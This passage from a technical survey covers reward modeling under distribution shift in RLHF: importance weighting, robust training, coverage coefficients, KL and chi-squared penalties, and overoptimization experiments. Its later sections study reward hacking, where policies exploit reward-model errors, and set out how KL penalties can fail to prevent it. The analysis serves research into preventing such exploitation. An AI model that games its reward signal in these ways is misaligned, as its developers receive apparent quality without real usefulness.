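$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{e^{\,r(i) + \ln \pi(D \mid i)}}{\sum_{j \in D} e^{\,r(j) + \ln \pi(D \mid j)}}$$

Adding $\ln \pi(D \mid i)$ to each option's score during fitting therefore recovers $r$ from the sampled sets.

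The same situation arises when a pipeline takes a human-written response as the winner and draws the loser from a language model $\mu$. The probability of adding $j$ to a winner $i$ is $\mu(j)$, and the probability of adding $i$ to a winner $j$ is $\mu(i)$. A reward model fitted without the correction learns $r(i) - \ln\mu(i)$, which is the density-ratio reward from earlier. Suppose people write one response 30% of the time and another 10%, while the language model produces them 30% and 1% of the time. The uncorrected reward puts the first response 2.3 points below the second. Adding back the difference in $\ln \mu$, which is 3.4, gives the intended gap of 1.1 in favor of the first.

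Ordinary comparisons don't need the correction. The pipeline draws both candidates before a rater sees either, so $\pi(D \mid i)$ is the same whichever one wins, and the correction cancels. Where the correction does apply, it removes a sampling effect but can't fix a misspecified choice model. It assumes the model holds for the full set of options, including the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which near-duplicates violate.

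### Training for a set of distributions

A team that doesn't know exactly where its policy will end up might prefer a reward model that works reasonably well for many distributions. Distributionally robust training minimizes the worst average loss over a set of distributions:

$$\min_r \; \max_{Q \,:\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \| P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(r)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a comparison, $P$ is the distribution at the center of the set, and $\rho$ is the set's radius. The worst distribution in the set is usually proportional to $P e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ shrinks as $\rho$ grows, so training gives more weight to the comparisons on which the reward model currently has the highest loss.

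A reward model can have high loss on a pair even when its prediction is perfect, because raters disagree. In the A, B, C example, raters prefer B to A 55% of the time, so a perfect prediction has an average loss of 0.688 on that pair. The lowest possible losses on the other two pairs are 0.673 and 0.325. If the set includes every distribution over the three pairs, the best worst-case loss is therefore 0.688, and reaching it requires fitting the A–B pair exactly. The other two pairs affect the solution only if their losses rise above 0.688. Robust training thus concentrates on the pair that divides raters most evenly, regardless of how often any policy would produce it.

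A smaller radius limits this but makes the center more important. If $P$ is the distribution of the existing comparisons, the reward model is protected only against shifts near the old data. Covering a policy that is 10 nats away per response would take a radius of 20 nats for pairs. A set that large also includes any distribution that puts all its probability on one comparison whose probability under $P$ is at least one in 485 million. Guarding against such distributions would make the reward model too cautious to be useful.

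Some versions of robust training use the worst case over named groups, such as prompt types or source datasets, which requires choosing groups instead of a center. Robust training also changes example weights during optimization, so the results of Zhai and colleagues apply to it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which robust training worked as intended in large networks only with regularization.

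### Naming the target

Importance weighting requires a target distribution, which is the numerator of every weight. The policy being trained is the obvious candidate, but it changes with every update. Recomputing the weights and retraining the reward model each time would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues do it only after long stretches of policy training. They also need the probability that the original model gave to every response. Merged public datasets often don't record which model wrote a response, let alone its probability.

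A team could also reasonably choose a different target, such as weighting responses by how often users will see them, or weighting each distinct answer equally so that the ranking doesn't depend on how often a generator produces each one. In the running example, the first choice could rank B first, and the second would favor A. Covariate-shift theory can help estimate how much data either choice needs, but choosing between them requires a judgment about what the reward model is for.

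## Reweighting preference data: methods and results

Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling applies importance weights to the reward model while the policy is still in training. Ackermann and colleagues got better policies from this method than from standard methods in all their main tests, but it is much less certain that the weights caused the improvement.

### Training in rounds

The method alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward model, without collecting new labels:

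1. Draw pairs of responses from the starting policy, label them and fit a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy on that reward model, with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting policy.
3. For each labeled pair, divide the probability of the two responses under the current policy by their probability under the starting policy.
4. Refit the reward model to the same pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by a weight based on that ratio.
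5. Make the current policy the new reference policy for the KL penalty, and train it further on the refitted reward model.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

The reference policy moves because, after reweighting, the reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best possible one for the current policy as the data grow. Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. A largest weight of 10 therefore requires about 100 times as much data as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

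The first test of the method was a toy problem in which each response is a point in a plane. The true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, too small to fit them all. Ordinary training stalled, but refitting with full importance weights brought the policy close to the best possible one in three rounds. This is good evidence that weighting can help when the reward model is misspecified and both densities are known exactly.

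In the language-model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model replaced human raters. The main task was TL;DR, in which a model summarizes Reddit posts. The Skywork model labeled 278,496 pairs of summaries, and later compared each trained policy's summaries with reference summaries. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons each policy won, along with results for a chatbot task. The baseline is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except that the 6.9B model used a related algorithm called GRPO.

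| Task and model | Starting policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
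| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others each come from one. The gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since PPO did worse with it than with the smaller Pythia model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the Skywork judge for both labeling and evaluation, Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three rounds. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, modestly longer than the 549 minutes for PPO with the same number of training samples.

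The Skywork judge always chose the response it scored higher, so its labels contained no disagreement. The weights could therefore correct only for the reward models' limited capacity. These experiments don't test the weights on data where raters disagree.

### What the weights contributed

Ackermann and colleagues used both flattening and relative weights. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are a pair's probabilities under the starting and current policies, its weight is

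$$w = \left(\frac{P_1}{0.9\,P_0 + 0.1\,P_1}\right)^{0.001}$$

The exponent turns the fraction's upper limit of 10 into 1.0023, so a pair's weight rises by at most 0.23%, however much likelier the pair becomes. (With flattening alone, a pair that becomes 100 nats likelier would have a weight of 1.105.) A pair that becomes less likely by 100 nats, a factor of about $10^{43}$, still has a weight of 0.905. Even if half the pairs had a weight of 1.0023 and the other half 0.905, the effective sample size would be 99.7% of the actual one. The refitted reward model is therefore trained on almost the same weighted data as the original.

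Heavy flattening was hard to avoid. By the sample-size rule in the previous section, 278,496 pairs are enough for a policy about 6 nats per response from the starting one, but the policies in these experiments moved tens of nats away. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that their exponent roughly amounts to averaging the log ratio over tokens in the chatbot task, where responses had up to 106 tokens. But averaging would take an exponent of about 0.009, which is larger than theirs, so their weights are even flatter.

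An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, suggests that most of the gain comes instead from moving the reference policy. In a single run with Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting PPO's internal estimate of expected reward, as the full method does between rounds, gave 60.0%. Moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Moving the reference policy alone therefore produced about two thirds of the three-round gain, and the remaining four points are hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

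The strength of the weighting made no consistent difference either. Without the mixture in the denominator, the win rates after two rounds were 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The weights ranged from nearly equal at 0.001 to very unequal at 0.03, where a pair that has become 100 nats less likely has a weight of only 0.05.

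Ackermann and colleagues didn't report the most informative control, which is to refit the reward model with equal weights. Refitting might help by itself. If each round reached its ideal policy, the policy after three rounds would be

$$\pi_4(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+r_2(x,y)+r_3(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the successive reward models. Ordinary training would give the same policy if it used the average of the three reward models and a third of the penalty strength. Averaging tends to cancel errors that are peculiar to one training run, and this works with or without weights.

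Later results also suggest that the weights are unnecessary for much of the gain. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly moved the reference policy without refitting the reward model. With the same summarization task and judge, this raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, both higher than with the three-round method. But for Qwen 2.5 1.5B the win rate barely changed (82.5% and 82.0%), while the three-round method had reached 89.6%. The two papers used different algorithms and penalty strengths, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

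Moving the reference policy also loosens the KL penalty, but weakening the penalty instead worked less well in both papers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that long training between moves leads the policy to regions where small changes hardly affect its reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. In one run, the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses did fall as training settled after each move.

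The three-round recipe is worth trying, but a team that adopts it should run the equal-weight control. Each refit took about 42 minutes in these experiments, much less time than training the policy.

### Weighting by the current policy alone

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) uses a simpler weight that doesn't require knowing which model wrote the responses. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

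$$\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. They recompute the weights throughout training but treat them as constants when calculating the gradient.

In their derivation, they imagine drawing pairs from the current policy and keeping those that already have a label in the dataset. A labeled pair would then appear with probability proportional to the product above. But responses that the generator is more likely to produce also appear in the dataset more often, so the weighted data follow a distribution proportional to $\mu(y \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$ instead of $\pi(y \mid x)$. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the correction is valid only if $\mu$ is uniform.

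In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the generator and the current policy both produce them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The data already match the policy, so importance weights would all be 1. Weighting by the policy's probabilities instead squares the frequencies, which become 48.8%, 48.8% and 2.4% after rescaling. If the policy shifts to producing each response a third of the time, weights based on its probabilities are all equal, and C stays at 10% of the data, too rare for A to rank first. WPO implicitly measures the policy's probability relative to a base measure that counts every string as one unit, while importance weighting measures it relative to the generator.

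In practice, Zhou and colleagues modify the weights, because the probability of a whole response is tiny and varies enormously. They take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes most of the effect of length. Their preferred version also divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token drawn from the policy at that point:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

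If the policy chose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at each step, a long response drawn from it would have a weight of about 0.61 without the division and 0.89 with it. The division therefore brings the weights of the policy's own responses closer to 1, which fixes much of the first problem in the example. The second problem remains because the formula still doesn't account for the generator.

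Even so, WPO often improves on DPO. Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, with five runs each. Switching from DPO to WPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The version without the division reached 22.0% on Mistral.

These gains may not come from correcting the distribution. An importance weight depends on both responses in a pair in the same way, but Zhou and colleagues found that weighting only by the losing response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the winning response was usually worse than DPO. This is plausibly because DPO lowers the probability of losing responses, which helps little when the policy would hardly ever write them.

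Ackermann and colleagues also tested the version of WPO without the division on data from a known starting policy. It beat DPO by 1.0 to 3.3 points in three of their six settings, was about equal in one, and was worse on both chatbot tests. WPO is therefore a reasonable heuristic when the generator's probabilities are unavailable, as they are for UltraFeedback's GPT-4 responses, but its weights shouldn't be interpreted as importance weights.

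### Adapting without likelihood ratios

Other methods use unlabeled responses from the new distribution and avoid calculating probabilities. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) proposed one called DIAL, which trains a reward model on labeled source pairs while making its internal representations of source and target responses similar. A second output, called the critic, learns to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations as the rest of the network learns to reduce it. This distance is the least average distance that points would have to move to turn one set into the other.

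Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table compares it with reward models trained on labels from only the source or only the target. The first three rows give accuracy, averaged over several test sets, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
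| Formal text to noisy internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labeled examples to a full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Parts of essays to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did well when the same content appeared in another language, but much less well when the task changed. On essays, adding a language-modeling loss on the source responses gave a slightly higher correlation than DIAL, at 0.562.

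In a separate experiment, Wu and Choudhury adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses after every pass of PPO. Each prompt called for the policy either to comply or to refuse. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model, but judging whether a response should comply or refuse is much simpler than comparing open-ended answers.

The main risk is that representations can match for the wrong reason. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that learns to pick a vegetable out of a group of fruits and must then pick a fruit out of a group of vegetables. The model could match the two sets of representations and still have learned only to reject fruit. Their error bound doesn't rule this out, because the bound depends on the distance between the original texts, which training can't change.

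DIAL also assumes that good responses are about as common in the policy's output as in the source data, where half of the labeled responses are winners and half are losers. If a trained policy writes mostly good responses, its representations can match the source only if some of those responses are represented like losers. This problem is likely to grow as the policy improves.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, address a different symptom, which is that a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt tend to move closer together as the policy changes. An updated version appeared as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025). The method draws $k$ responses $s_1,\dots,s_k$ per prompt from the current policy and measures the spread of their scores:

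$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r(x,s_i)-r(x,s_j)|\big)$$

Each update begins with a trial step that increases $J$. The method then computes the ordinary loss gradient on old labeled pairs at the trial parameters and applies it to the original parameters. This favors reward models for which spreading out the new scores also lowers the loss on the old labels.

Dou and colleagues repeated the process for several rounds using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and compared responses on 100 prompts per task. On the helpfulness task, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting one 39% of the time after one round, 73% after three and 67% after four. The harmlessness results also peaked in the third round, and the summarization results peaked in the fourth. In each task's best round, the policy beat standard PPO by 65% to 5% on helpfulness, 54% to 15% on harmlessness and 62% to 31%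 on summaries, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Human evaluators gave similar results.

Choosing the best round favors the new method, and Dou and colleagues don't report what several rounds would achieve with an ordinary reward model. Another problem is that the objective $J$ rewards a gap between two scores regardless of which response is better. Scores may have moved closer together because the policy's responses really have become more alike, in which case spreading the scores out would be a mistake.

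Another option is to invent labels for the new responses. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten responses, groups them by meaning and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. The answer the policy gives most often is therefore labelled better. The method did worse than PPO in three of four settings. For Pythia 1B on summaries, it scored 57.1% against PPO's 62.9%.

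### Signs that reweighting is failing

Reweighting is often difficult because nobody knows the generator's probabilities. Even if a dataset names the model, the ratio also depends on the sampling settings. Ackermann and colleagues, for example, drew the labeled pairs at temperature 1.0 but the policy's training responses at 0.7. A ratio calculated at temperature 1.0 for both would weight the data toward a different distribution from the one the reward model scores during policy training. Some sampling methods also exclude unlikely tokens, and no weight can bring back responses that the generator could never produce. As noted earlier, an average weight far from 1 is a warning sign.

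Advertising systems often have the same problem. *Beyond IPS* (2026) estimates the missing ratios from data and weights its reward model toward a mixture of several policies under consideration. For language models, a team could train a classifier to tell old responses from new ones, using equal numbers of each, then use its odds as the ratio. If the classifier is almost always right, the distributions barely overlap and reweighting is unlikely to work.

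Weights that don't involve the generator avoid the problem. Examples are the clone weights described earlier and the weights that Wang and colleagues computed in *Patterning in Practice* from each pair's estimated effect on test loss. A team can also move the policy closer to the data. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a Qwen model on preference data collected for a different model family, and standard DPO converged slowly. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, then using the result as the reference policy, made training more stable.

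When a pipeline picks one of 17 models at random to write each response, the denominator of the response's weight should be its average probability under all 17, not its probability under the model that wrote it. Pooling datasets can also break the covariate-shift assumption, because different datasets have different raters and instructions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on HelpSteer3 was 79.3% accurate on that dataset, 73.5% on UltraFeedback and 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The same model reached 72.6% on the Anthropic data when trained on it. Part of that gap may come from different prompts and responses, but weights can't fix the part that comes from different standards. A team can look for different standards by checking accuracy separately for each source. If reweighting improves accuracy on one source and reduces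 it on another, their standards may differ.

Length can dominate the weights because a response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the new policy gives each token of the old responses a log probability that is 0.02 nats lower on average. A typical response of 50 tokens then has a weight of 0.37, and one of 500 tokens has a weight of 0.000045. The reward model would learn almost entirely from short responses. A team can detect this by comparing the weighted average length of the old responses with the average length of the new policy's responses. The two should match if the weights work. Averaging over tokens, as WPO does, limits the problem, but the result is no longer an importance weight.

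The last failure is a collapse in effective sample size. If the pairs' log weights are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of $s$ nats, the effective sample size is about $e^{-s^2}$ times the actual one. With a standard deviation of 3 nats, the 278,496 pairs in the summarization experiments would have an effective sample size of only about 34. Two signs of collapse are that a handful of pairs carry most of the total weight and that repeated fits give very different rewards. Raising the weights to the power $0.83/s$ would keep the effective sample size at about half the actual one. If the policy has moved far, an effective sample size near 100% of the actual one is also suspicious, because it usually means that flattening has removed the correction.

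Testing whether the weights helped requires at least a few fresh labels on the new policy's own responses, because accuracy on held-out old comparisons doesn't measure it. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports a similar result for a retrieval system. Removing the importance weights made the system better at reproducing the most successful actions in its logs, but worsened three estimates of how well the new policy would perform. For a reward model, the equivalent of those estimates is accuracy on the new policy's responses.

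## Checking coverage and collecting new comparisons

Importance weights change how much each comparison counts, but they can't add comparisons that nobody made. A finite dataset can miss some kinds of response entirely, even though a language model gives every string a positive probability and its support therefore contains anything another model could write. Suppose one kind of response has a probability of one in a million. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, and the chance that none of them is of this kind is $(1-10^{-6})^{200{,}000}$, or about 82%. In that case, the reward model has to extrapolate its score for this kind of response from other responses, however they are weighted.

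It is also hard to tell how rare a kind of response is when a sample contains none of it. If none of 200,000 independent responses are of that kind, its probability could still be as high as 1.5 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a policy that answers ten million requests a day would produce about 150 such responses a day.

### Coverage coefficients

A coverage coefficient measures how well the candidate distribution $\mu$ represents a policy $\pi$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use

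$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. It is 1 when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favors responses that are rare in the data. It also equals the average squared importance weight, so its reciprocal is the fraction of the sample size that survives weighting. A stricter version takes the largest ratio instead of the average.

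The coefficient limits how much worse a reward model can get when the policy changes. If $e(y)$ is the reward error on a response, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e(y)^2\big]}$$

In the South African example, suppose the newer model wrote the responses in the data. The older model's coefficient is then 12.95, and the root-mean-square error on the newer model's responses is 0.97. The inequality limits the average error on the older model's responses to 3.51, and the actual average error is 3.35.

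Covering every policy is much harder than covering one good policy. With the same data, a policy that always answers "Jacob Zuma" has a coefficient of 20, the highest possible here, while one that always gives the cautious answer has a coefficient of 1.25. A training method that uses the reward model's scores without adjustment needs enough data for the worst case, because an error in those scores could lead it to any policy. A pessimistic method, which discounts high scores on poorly covered responses, needs only enough data to cover the good policy.

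These ratios treat every string as unrelated, but reward models generalize. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the reward is a linear function of the features, the reward gap between the first two responses equals the gap between the second and third. Comparing the first two therefore determines the third's reward, even though it never appears in the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage by how much the features vary, which can give a far smaller coefficient but helps only if the features capture what raters care about.

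### What one dataset can guarantee

Song and colleagues compared the coverage that offline contrastive methods, such as DPO, and online reinforcement learning require when both use the same comparisons. The offline methods use only the labeled responses. Online reinforcement learning also calculates the reward and the KL penalty on responses that the policy generates during training, which doesn't require new labels.

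Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. Suppose it produces the other two equally often, both have a true reward of 0, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal policy also produces each half the time. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by only 0.01 on both, both probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.01/0.1}$, or 0.905, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so the penalized objective is minus infinity, even though the reward error is tiny on everything the reference policy produces.

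A real reference policy would give the third response some probability, but that hardly helps. If the probability is one in a million, the implicit reward of the third response is 1.15. Even if its true reward is −5, the difference adds less than 0.00004 to the average squared error, and the policy still gives this response 9.5% of the time.

Song and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for DPO under global coverage, which requires $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to be at most some constant $C$ for every policy and response. The trained policy then falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared reward error on the reference policy's responses.

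Online training needs less coverage if the learned rewards are bounded. Suppose every learned reward lies between $-R$ and $R$. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero, and its average reward can be at most $2R$ higher. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The data need to cover only policies within that divergence, and the loss is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the largest ratio among them.

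The result requires bounded rewards, because a reward model that gave the third response an unlimited score would mislead online training too. Developers can bound rewards by clipping or normalizing scores. The proof also requires preferences that follow Bradley–Terry, responses drawn from the reference policy, and a policy that maximizes the penalized objective. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee can be very weak. With rewards between −5 and 5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the limit is 100 nats, which allows a policy to always give a response that the reference policy produces with probability $e^{-100}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be exponentially large.

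They also tested a hybrid that adds a KL penalty, calculated on the policy's own unlabeled responses, to DPO. On summarization, this raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It also reduced the divergence from 45 to 27 nats for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. The results support the diagnosis, but the policies still moved a long way from the reference policy.

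### How optimization leaves the covered region

The ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so it can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by two points, and all other responses have equal rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the trained policy gives that response 99.8% of the time. Yet the error adds only 0.000004 to the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. Low error on the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy earns.

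A guarantee requires a measure of error that accounts for rare responses. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the regret of always choosing the highest-scoring response is at most proportional to the cube root of the squared reward error. But they measure error by weighting every possible response equally, so the small average error above wouldn't be enough to guarantee low regret. Without clear preferences, halving the bound takes an eightfold reduction in squared error. The bound improves when the best response is clearly better than the others, and in the limit, halving the squared error is enough to halve the bound.

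Researchers call the resulting decline in true quality overoptimization. In the classic experiments, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. Gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. They also varied the number of comparisons but found no clear scaling law for how that number affected the results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a new prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no method can raise the average reward by more than

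$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The square root comes from choosing the best of many random draws. The best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean, and $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ responses. If $p$ is 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.6\sigma$, and ten times as many allow $4.2\sigma$. The matching KL budget is about $\ln(pM)$, which rises from 5.7 to 8.0 nats with the tenfold increase. A larger budget gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors without adding information about which responses are good.

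To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square-root-of-logarithm law explained 97–99% of the variation in gold reward and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. The law also held with noisy labels and for both best-of-N selection and adjusting the policy's probabilities. This is good evidence that more comparisons from a fixed distribution bring rapidly diminishing returns. The exact budget is harder to apply, because a team doesn't know $p$ and a policy can use nats on changes of wording that don't affect quality.

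Other recent results give reason not to treat a particular KL value as safe. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested training that rewards entropy instead of closeness to a reference policy. Divergence grew steadily without immediate collapse in Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model severely overoptimized with similar divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization occurs across alignment methods and model sizes, sometimes within the first pass through the data.

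### What different penalties charge for

KL and chi-squared penalties both use the reference policy as their base measure, but the chi-squared penalty is much larger for responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while the chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself. Moving 10% of a policy's probability to a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million adds about 1.1 nats of KL divergence but about 10,000 units of chi-squared divergence.

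Huang and colleagues argue that chi-squared divergence is the right penalty because it equals the coverage coefficient minus one, up to a constant factor. By the inequality above, it therefore tracks how inaccurate the reward model could be on the policy's responses. Their method, χPO, replaces the log ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry and the model class is rich enough, how much data χPO needs depends on coverage of one good policy instead of all policies. However, the best penalty strength depends on quantities that a team doesn't know.

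Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and $n$ comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$. The fourth response, worth 0, has the remaining probability. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, so the reward model may confuse the two. If it does, with 1,000 comparisons and $\beta$ at 0.05, DPO would give the worthless rare response 96% of the time, while χPO would give it about 0.5% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 would reduce DPO's rate to 1%, but DPO would then give the fourth response 7% of the time. They prove with a more elaborate example that no choice of $\beta$ lets DPO match χPO's guarantee.

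They also compared the two methods on summarization, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
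| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With standard settings (the first row), the difference is within the margin of error. But χPO tolerates long training and a weak penalty much better, which matters most to teams that lack the resources to tune carefully.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to pairwise preference models. Huang and colleagues prove that without Bradley–Terry, good coverage of the Nash policy is not enough for any algorithm to find it reliably. A team also needs to know how that policy performs against opponents that may be missing from the data.

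*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose this probability is $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy. A policy can raise its average learned reward by about 10 by choosing responses with errors above 1,000 just 1% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Choosing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gives a similar gain with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The learned reward can therefore rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero, even if the policy is no more useful than the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second.

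If the tail is exponential, $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires about 10 nats in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails were therefore probably not an urgent problem for those models, but the independence assumption is doubtful in practice. Bounding the reward prevents the extreme failure but not ordinary overoptimization, which the two-point error above was enough to cause.

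In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. They call a learned reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The same reward function can therefore be a good proxy for one reference policy and useless for another. A policy that exploits errors in the proxy but still earns slightly more true reward than the reference policy isn't hacking by this definition.

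If the correlation is $\rho$, they prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the improvement over the reference policy, each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under that policy, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from it. With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 4, raising the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement of 0.7. At a divergence of 12, the same rise in the proxy guarantees nothing.

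In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The median true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. This is strong evidence for using a penalty, but the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. For agents that take many steps, they recommend measuring divergence over the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because small changes in behavior can accumulate. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies with similar action probabilities led to very different blood glucose levels.

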